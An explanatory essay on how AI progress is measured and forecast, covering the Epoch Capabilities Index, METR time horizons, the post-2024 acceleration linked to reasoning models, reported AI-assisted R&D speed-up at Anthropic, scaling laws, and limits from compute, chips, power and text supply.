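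Language abilities have no common compute threshold either. The abilities in Wei and colleagues' list first appeared with training compute of 9 × 10¹⁹ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a 28,000-fold range. Even the lowest figure is more than 100 times the compute used to train AlexNet, so thresholds of this kind can't explain why image recognition improved in 2012.

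## Can the pace of progress be measured, and has it changed?

No single test can show how fast AI as a whole is improving, because different abilities appear at very different scales. Most benchmarks are also informative for only a short time. A new one is usually too hard for almost every model, so scores stay near zero even as the models improve. Scores then rise quickly until the best models get nearly everything right, and the benchmark can no longer measure further improvement. For example, OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.

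Comparing many benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone who had followed speech recognition scores until 2013 might have estimated the scores for 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension scores would start rising quickly after 2016.

### Joining benchmarks on one scale

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues used models that had taken several benchmarks to connect the benchmarks with one another. They assumed that a model's score follows

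score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and is high when the questions are about equally hard. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

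The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A program adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula matched the scores as closely as possible. The fit did not use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

They estimated a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The table shows the scores that the formula gives from these values on WinoGrande and two invented benchmarks.

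| Benchmark | Slope α | Difficulty D | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1 | 0 | 83% | 93% |
| Invented, medium | 3 | 2 | 23% | 88% |
| Invented, hard | 3 | 4 | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The same difference in capability adds 10 percentage points on the easy benchmark, more than 60 on the medium one and less than 2 on the hard one. The difference in capability can also be calculated from the scores. Those on the medium benchmark imply that α(C − D) is about −1.2 for GPT-4 and 1.95 for GPT-5, and dividing the difference between these two values by the slope of 3 gives 1.05.

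The scale has no natural zero or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if they all double and every slope halves. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model, uses the same method but sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit on Ho and colleagues' scale equals about 24 ECI points.

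A single number fits the data fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

### Time horizons

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress in human working time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish an hour-long task in minutes.

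To cover a wide range of difficulty, METR combined three sets of tasks, mostly in software. The shortest are 66 single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The longest are research problems on which most experts make progress if they have a full eight hours. METR timed people on the tasks, had each model attempt them, and fitted a curve of the form

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)),

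where t is the time a person takes, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is a slope. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. It then succeeds at 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only about 12 minutes, so the required success rate matters a great deal.

This is the same formula as the ECI's, with the logarithm of the horizon as the capability and the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty. The two measures also agree closely in practice. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons. In their fit, the horizon doubles with about every 4.5 ECI points.

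The estimates for individual models are imprecise. In METR's data, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 is 91 minutes, with an interval from 46 to 163, and that of xAI's Grok 4 is 110 minutes, with an interval from 48 to 232. The estimates become less precise as models improve, because the point at which a model fails half the time is hard to locate when it rarely fails. METR revised its tasks in January 2026, but METR (2026) acknowledges that the new set still has relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do. By April, Lee (2026) was suggesting in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

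The shape of the fitted curve can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some very short tasks, and counting those failures as successes reduces its estimated horizon by about a quarter. The curve has a single slope for all task lengths, so perfect scores on short tasks make it steeper, and it reaches 50% success at a shorter length.

### The change in 2024

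Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures for a change of pace: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, it compared a straight line, a line with a possible bend, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and five smooth curves that grow steeper, including one that reaches infinity at a finite date.

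A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, even if the pace of progress hasn't changed. So Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data and measured how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

Three of the four measures had sped up. For these, fitting separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, generally gave the best predictions. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the smooth curves predicted nearly as well, so the test is better evidence that progress sped up than of how. The test also can't separate the effect of written reasoning from that of two other changes in the same period, heavier use of reinforcement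 learning (training that rewards successful answers) and more computing for each answer.

The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

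With data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 points a year for other models. On the day o1-preview came out, the two trend lines are 4.7 points apart. That jump equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate, a much smaller discontinuity than AI Impacts calculated for AlexNet. It is also no larger than the uncertainty in many individual scores, such as o1-mini's, which has a 90% interval of 133 to 138. The faster rate has mattered more than the jump because it adds about an extra 8 points every year.

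The date of the change is less certain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The 90% interval for the date, March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before their release. One likely reason for the early date is that the analysis required the trend lines before and after the change to meet. Without a jump between them, the bend had to come earlier for the second line to reach the higher scores in time. When extended backwards, the two lines from the later analysis cross in about February 2024.

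Ho and colleagues also found a bend in April 2024, with a 1.95-fold increase in the rate. But their test produced false positives 38% of the time on simulated data with no acceleration. Epoch AI's predictions of later data are therefore much better evidence than the bend alone.

### Are the steps on the scale equal?

The arbitrary zero and unit of the ECI don't affect these comparisons. Ho and colleagues found a rate of 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after, and converting these rates into ECI points doesn't change their ratio.

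The shape of σ is a more serious problem because it is an assumption. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as the same improvement as going from 50% to 73%. Another curve could fit the scores about as well but stretch the upper part of the scale. Progress that looks steady under σ would then look like acceleration, or the reverse.

How large an improvement looks depends on the scale used to measure it, as two versions of Claude show. Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had one of 719 minutes. In minutes, this gain is larger than all the progress from the first language models to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is 1.3 doublings. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher, which is about four months of progress at the recent rate.

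The choice of tests could also have produced part of the acceleration. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 involve mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. An index that adds such tests could rise faster without a matching improvement in other abilities. The same emphasis would affect the mathematics index and the time horizon, whose longer tasks are mostly programming. The three measures that sped up are therefore not independent evidence of acceleration. The only measure that did not speed up was WeirdML, whose content did not shift in this way.

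This seems unlikely to explain the whole acceleration, since the reasoning models did become much better at mathematics and programming. But it limits the finding to that kind of work. Epoch AI itself warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check automatically, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check whether an answer is right.

### Anthropic since October 2025

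METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026, after its researchers spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewing staff. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

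METR's overall estimate is slightly more cautious, putting the speed-up on well-specified tasks at a factor of about 2, though it says the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but considers this number very uncertain.

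Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to verify, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own staff disagreed about parts of the evidence.

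The public evidence is weaker. The blogger Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that released models alone could show a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. An earlier estimate in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. Adding newer unreleased models raised it to 1.9.

Some of Anthropic's gain also came from catching up with other companies. On the public ECI, its best model rose from 150.0 in November 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of about 23 points a year. The best model from any company rose from 153.1 to 162.5 over almost the same period, or about 17 points a year. These rates depend heavily on the start and end dates chosen. By 1 September, no model had beaten the June record, and Epoch AI's trend line had moved about 2.5 points above it. Up to that point, the released models as a group show no clear acceleration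 beyond the one in 2024.

METR also cautions that the index may overstate the improvement in general ability, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because making individuals faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

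### Faster progress without faster growth in compute

The ECI model gives a rough split of progress between compute and everything else. Ho and colleagues estimated that capability rises by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of training compute rises by 1. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, which adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year. They estimated that better algorithms would add another 0.30 units a year with compute held fixed. The total of 0.57 is close to the observed rise of 0.55, so compute supplied roughly half of the progress.

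If Anthropic's progress rose from 0.55 to 1.05 units a year while its training compute kept growing fivefold each year, compute would still supply only 0.27 units. The contribution from everything else would have to nearly triple, from 0.28 to 0.78. The exact figures depend on the estimated effect of compute, which varied from 0.12 to 0.20 between families of models. In each case, though, steady growth in training compute can explain steady progress but not a doubling of the rate.

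Other resources may explain part of the doubling. Besides computing for the final training run, researchers need computing for experiments and AI assistants, as well as salaries and data. Money for these has grown faster and faster. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, according to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*. This is compatible with METR's finding, which rules out only faster growth in training compute. The economists would count spending on AI assistants as an input, while METR would count it as the use of AI.

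If METR is right about the 80%, the recent change looks like a usefulness threshold, where models became good enough to speed up the research that produces the next models. Training compute would then be an indirect cause, because it helped models reach that threshold, but its growth rate didn't change when they did.

### Benchmarks and real work

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee useful work. METR's *Notes* describes a test in which AI agents wrote changes to existing software. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

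Naam makes a broader version of this criticism by comparing time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At OpenAI, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and at Google on tasks that take about 9 minutes. The OpenAI figure already includes Naam's allowance for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from ECI scores are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

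Much of this gap could come from whose time is measured. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold correction would leave a three- to fourfold gap, which Naam attributes to real work being messier than benchmark tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

A constant gap would not affect estimates of the pace of progress, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. But five months is a short period, and the tasks may have changed. Staff probably give better models harder and vaguer work, which would hold down the success rate even if the models were improving quickly.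 A company could check whether the models or the tasks had changed by saving a sample of real tasks from June and giving the same ones to each new model.

### Counting results

Another way to measure progress is to count what people achieve with AI. A solved problem is a more natural unit than a point on an index, although some problems matter far more than others. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected such counts up to August 2026 and found very different patterns across fields.

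Discoveries of security flaws rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly, which may mean that many new flaws are minor or that attackers take time to use them. Progress in mathematics probably sped up too, but METR found this hard to measure. Submissions in combinatorics to a public archive of papers roughly doubled between January and July, but a paper doesn't necessarily contain an important result.

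By contrast, METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of improvement in algorithms. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 Elo points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, and that rate has not changed recently. The lack of a clear acceleration is surprising if AI has greatly sped up research on algorithms at Anthropic. Among other explanations, METR suggests that companies may be keeping their discoveries secret and that people may be spending much more on the search for security flaws than on other problems.

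For mathematics, METR also counted solutions to problems on existing lists. By mid-August 2026, AI had helped solve three of them that year, including one half of a two-part problem. Two of the three were on a list of 100 by the mathematician Ben Green, which had averaged just under two solutions a year from 2019 to 2025. METR calls this weak evidence of acceleration. Solutions to the much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős seem to have sped up in 2024 and again in 2026, when many came from AI. But METR had to estimate the date of each solution from the paper cited for it, and it has no good explanation for the 2024 rise.

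A count of solved problems can rise suddenly even when capability improves steadily, if the problems are hard enough. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem follows the ECI formula with a slope of 3, and its capability rises by 0.55 units a year. The odds of success then grow about fivefold each year. If the model can solve 0.1% of problems at the start, it can solve 0.5% after one year, 3% after two, 12% after three and 42% after four. On a list of 100 problems, the expected number solved would be less than one after the first year, about 3 after the second and about 42 after the fourth.

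This would be a usefulness threshold, at which models become good enough to be worth trying on famous problems. The three solutions up to August 2026 are too few to tell whether real problems follow this pattern. More attempts could also raise the count, since people are more willing to pay for long runs once a few have succeeded. Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check a formal proof, so a rise there is little evidence about fields where nobody can quickly check an answer.

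Like a benchmark, a fixed list of problems eventually runs out, so the rate at which models solve them must fall to zero however good the models have become. The rate starts to fall sooner if the hardest problems come last. To separate the effect of better models from that of more attempts, researchers could give models from different years the same computing budget for each problem and compare how many they solve.

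## Can the progress be projected?

A full projection has to connect computing and data to a model's loss, the loss to benchmark scores, and the scores to work that people would pay for. Forecasters have done much better at the first of these steps than at the last.

### From compute to loss

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss followed smooth power laws. With ample text, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. A tenfold increase in compute, used optimally, cut it by about 11%. They concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text.

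Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should each grow about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to how the earlier study measured short training runs. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model's weights as training proceeds, on a schedule set for the full run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and measured the loss partway through, when the adjustments were still large. A run scheduled to be short would have reached a lower loss on the same text. Most of the models in the earlier study were also much smaller than those Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained.

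Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β,

where L is the loss and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the penalties for a limited model and limited text. They published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

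These values turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β to two digits made the fit worse. They estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original values imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used.

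The table applies the corrected formula to DeepMind's Gopher, to Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained with about the same compute, and to an imaginary model with 100 times Chinchilla's compute.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for model size | Penalty for text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
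| 100 times the compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Gopher was too large for the amount of text it learned from. By this formula, a smaller model trained on more text would have reached the same loss with half the compute. The hundredfold increase lowers the loss by only 0.088, equivalent to raising the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token from 13.9% to 15.2%.

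The loss can be projected more reliably than its eventual limit, E. The original and corrected values of E come from largely the same experiments, yet they differ by 0.12, more than the whole gain from the hundredfold increase. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits existing runs well but predicts larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute widens.

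The most impressive early forecast came from OpenAI, which controlled the whole process. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's loss on its own program code, which was not in the training text. OpenAI trained small models by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law plus a constant to their losses. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using partial results, and the final loss fell very close to the curve. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

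These studies date from a period when nearly all training compute went into predicting text. Even for that kind of training, developers now deliberately use more text than the 20-to-1 ratio calls for. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

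Reinforcement learning has no equally well-tested scaling law. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the share of unseen problems solved, R, as compute C increased. The results fitted an S-shaped curve,

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B),

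where R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and B the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run closely predicted the next 50,000.

That is an extrapolation by a factor of 2, while the prediction of GPT-4's loss was an extrapolation by a factor of 10,000. The ceiling also applies to only one training method. Calculating the network's final layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61%, and some methods that looked better with little compute had lower ceilings than the alternatives.

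It isn't even clear that scores are nearing a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Both fitted the observed scores almost perfectly. Extrapolations were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning. An invented example shows why the choice between the curve and the line matters. It has a starting score of 20%, a ceiling of 60%, C_mid = 10 and B = 1.

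| Compute | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | 47% | 47% |
| 40 | 52% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 84% |

Someone with data up to 20 units could not choose between the curves, and a test at 40 would probably not settle it either.

Developers can also improve scores by letting a model work longer on each answer. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the cost of this extra computing recurs with every question. A $100 million training run adds 10 cents to each answer when spread over a billion answers, but an extra dollar of computing for each of those answers would cost $1 billion.

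How much this helps depends on the task. In a 2026 study led from the UK AI Security Institute, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave models far larger token budgets than published tests usually allow. The limit was 10 million tokens instead of about 1 million on FrontierMath, and 5 million instead of 64,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. Scores on both kept rising well past the usual limits, and newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. A trend based on a fixed small budget can therefore understate progress.

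The highest scores may be hard to reproduce in practice. In one version of the experiment, the program told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again, up to 999 times. Few users have a program that can check answers this way. The FrontierMath sample also had only 12 problems. Still, the result means a forecast of a benchmark score is incomplete unless it states how much compute the model may use per question.

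### From loss to benchmark scores

Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, although the corrected formula gives a difference of only 0.026 between their losses. A 1% error in forecasting the loss could therefore lead to a large error in predicting an exam score.

OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-4's scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which changes more smoothly than the pass rate itself. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for the group shown in the report and almost as good for four others, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

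The method works only if the small models sometimes succeed. A new ability would matter most on problems that no small model can solve, and the logarithm can't be estimated for those problems. OpenAI also gave an example of a trend that reversed. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better than any of them.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends OpenAI's approach by counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The exponent for compute rises from 0.12 to 0.38 as k increases. Ten times the compute removes 24% of the part of the error measure that compute can reduce at the lower exponent, and 58% at the higher one. The same models can seem to improve slowly or quickly depending on how many attempts they get.

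Overall, this link is unreliable. Patel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues that found that only a minority of scaling laws for particular tasks extrapolate well. The method Patel and colleagues developed does better at comparisons. It used small models to rank 25 collections of training text by how well a larger model would perform after training on each, with about one ten-thousandth of the compute that direct tests would take. Choosing the better of two options is easier than predicting a score, and it is often all a developer needs.

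### Capability forecasts and what 2026 brought

Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their capability scores instead of using the loss. In late 2025 they projected that the best models would improve by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) and reach about 4.4 units by October 2028. They converted the projected score into a time horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks).

These seem to be weeks of 168 hours rather than working weeks. Their conversion formula is

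time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58).

At a capability of 4.4 units, the formula gives a horizon of about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of continuous time or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The stated 17 weeks corresponds to a capability of about 4.5. Because of the exponent, an error of 0.1 units in capability changes the horizon by almost half.

The forecast has done well so far. Converted to the ECI, it implied a best score of about 161 in June 2026 and 164 at the start of September. The actual record was 162.5 both times. For February 2026, the formula implied a time horizon of roughly 9 hours, and METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide margin of error. But less than a third of the forecast period had passed by September.

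METR's original extrapolation did worse. In early 2025 METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 3.3 hours a year later, little more than a quarter of what Opus 4.6 achieved. METR had noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had few models on which to base a faster trend. Its forecast was worse despite using a longer record because the pace had changed during that period, and Ho and colleagues had more data from after the change.

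A straight line has worked so far, but the next two years may not follow it. Anthropic's rate of improvement has roughly doubled. If that faster improvement spread to the whole frontier from October 2026, capability in October 2028 would be 1.1 units above the forecast and the time horizon would be almost 60 times as long. A slowdown in spending would push both below the forecast.

### From scores to useful work

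Forecasters have the least evidence about when a better score makes a system worth using. Suppose they want to predict when AI can do software tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the 50% time horizon reaches that length at a capability of about 3.74, which their trend reaches around August 2027.

Real tasks seem to be harder than benchmark tasks. Naam's figures for work inside OpenAI suggested a horizon 33 times shorter than the one estimated from benchmarks. If the same gap applied here and stayed constant, the date would be delayed by about 21 months, to spring 2029, because a horizon that doubles about every four months grows 33-fold in about five doublings. Naam thinks the gap is widening, in which case the delay could be much longer.

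Even the later date would not be a forecast of adoption, because half the attempts would still fail, and checking a failed month-long task could waste days. Requirements also vary, so one trend in scores should lead to different adoption dates for different uses. Past forecasters have most often gone wrong at this step from scores to adoption.

### Two older forecasts

In 1976, Moravec forecast that a million dollars would buy human-equivalent computing power (about a million MIPS) within ten years. At mid-1980s workstation prices, that sum bought around 100 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of the target. Prices did not fall to the level he forecast until the early 2000s, and computers still lacked human-level vision then. He had overestimated how fast computing would become cheaper and underestimated how much of it was needed.

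His 1998 forecast was much better. He predicted affordable machines with 100 million MIPS (10¹⁴ instructions a second) in the 2020s. A graphics card released in 2022 at about $1,600 has a peak speed of roughly 8 × 10¹³ floating-point operations a second. Instructions and floating-point operations aren't identical units, but he was about right on when the hardware would arrive. AI also reached human level at many intellectual tasks in the 2020s.

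But the estimate covered only the computing needed to match a brain in operation, and training turned out to need far more. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, the training run for Grok 4 would take about 160,000 years. The systems that succeeded depended on companies willing to buy enormous numbers of chips, which a forecast based on the price of one machine could not account for.

Thompson and colleagues predicted almost the opposite in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, writing in 2020 that progress "along current lines is rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable". For each of several benchmarks, they fitted a relation between computing and error, then extended it to lower error rates. They projected that cutting the error on ImageNet from 11.5% to 5%, counting only a model's first answer, would take 100,000 times as much computing and cost about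 $100 billion.

The 2022 revision lists the best results achieved by then, which can be used to test the power-law projections of 2020. The last column below is calculated from those projections and is approximate because the original table rounds each figure to a power of ten.

| Benchmark | Error in 2020 | Error in 2022 | Extra computing implied by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 9.0% | 30 times |
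| Finding objects in pictures (MS COCO) | 46.7% | 36.7% | 80,000 times |
| Finding names in text (CoNLL 2003) | 6.5% | 5.4% | 50,000 times |
| English–French translation | 54.4% | 53.6% | 2 times |

For finding objects, the forecast implies a cost of about $80 billion, and nobody spent close to that. Better methods must have supplied nearly all of the gain. Thompson and colleagues had estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth about a tenfold increase in computing on ImageNet, which is far too little to explain the results for finding objects or names.

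They did not predict that progress would stop, but expected high costs to push researchers towards more efficient methods, which partly happened. They also did not claim to know the shape of the curve. An exponential relation fitted about as well as the power law, but implied that reaching 5% error on ImageNet would take 100 million times as much computing as the power law suggested. The revised version by Thompson and colleagues estimates that halving the error on ImageNet takes more than 5,000 times as much computing, with a range of 1,500 to 17,500.

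The warning about cost was less accurate. Training Grok 4 took about 5,000 times as much compute as the forecast's figure for the best ImageNet system of 2020. The forecast based the value of progress on error rates in a few academic tests, but companies found that language models could earn large revenues. A product with hundreds of millions of users could justify spending that a slightly better image classifier could not.

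### Can the inputs keep growing?

The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, if the largest run cost $500 million in 2025, the largest would cost $75 billion in 2029 and more than $3 trillion in 2032. Growth has to slow before then unless AI itself makes the economy much larger.

If budgets stopped growing, training compute would still grow by about 1.5 times a year as chips improved, instead of 5 times. In Ho and colleagues' model, the contribution from compute would fall to 0.07 units a year, and total progress would slow by about a third, from 0.57 to 0.37 units a year. The slowdown would be larger if algorithmic progress also depends on growing compute, as some evidence suggests.

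Chip production sets another limit. The capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing 5-fold. If the length of these runs stays the same, the largest run's share of new capacity doubles every year. A share of 2% would reach 100% within six years. Memory could become scarce sooner, since DRAM shipments have barely grown despite sharply rising prices. New factories could ease the shortage, but they take years to build.

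The power demand of the leading AI supercomputers has roughly doubled each year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The largest needed about 300 megawatts in early 2025. Five more doublings would bring that to around 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Developers can rely less on the power supply at any one site by spreading a training run over several, but the sites then need fast connections between them.

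Compute for reinforcement learning has had unusual room to grow. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for its earlier training on text. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. A developer starting at 3.75% can multiply this compute by 27, less than two tenfold increases, before it equals the compute for the rest of the training. After that, it can't grow much faster than the total budget. Part of the acceleration since 2024 could therefore be temporary.

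Text may run short before computing does. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 40 trillion tokens. The requirement grows with the square root of compute, or 2.2-fold a year if compute grows fivefold. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a wide margin of error. At that growth rate, the requirement would exceed the supply in about two and a half years. Developers can reuse text, train on pictures and video, or generate new examples with other models. Reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers a program can check, rather than more text. The shortage is therefore more likely to change how developers train models than to stop them.

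Storage is a minor constraint even after the recent price rises. The text collection that Hoffmann and colleagues used fills about 10.6 terabytes, which would cost around $370 to store at the South Korean disk price of February 2026. Storing all 300 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, would cost roughly $42,000. Writing good text and finding problems with reliable answers cost far more than storing them.

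### Forecasting past a threshold

A field's record of best scores omits methods that still score lower, as in the earlier example of two crossing curves, so forecasters need to measure those methods too. Khatri and colleagues do this for reinforcement learning by extrapolating the curves of competing methods before committing to a large run.

Success also changes how fast the inputs grow. Training compute grew about 40 million-fold from 2010 to 2022, but at its pre-2010 rate it would have grown only about 110-fold. A forecaster who assumed the old rate would have underestimated progress even with a perfect scaling law. It is better to make separate projections for whether or not a system becomes profitable, and to state the budget assumed in each.

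The functional form should be treated the same way. When two curves fit equally well, the distance between their projections is part of the uncertainty, even if each has a narrow error margin. Testing the curves on data that came after the fit, as Epoch AI did, can rule out some of them, but it can't detect a change that hasn't yet affected the data.

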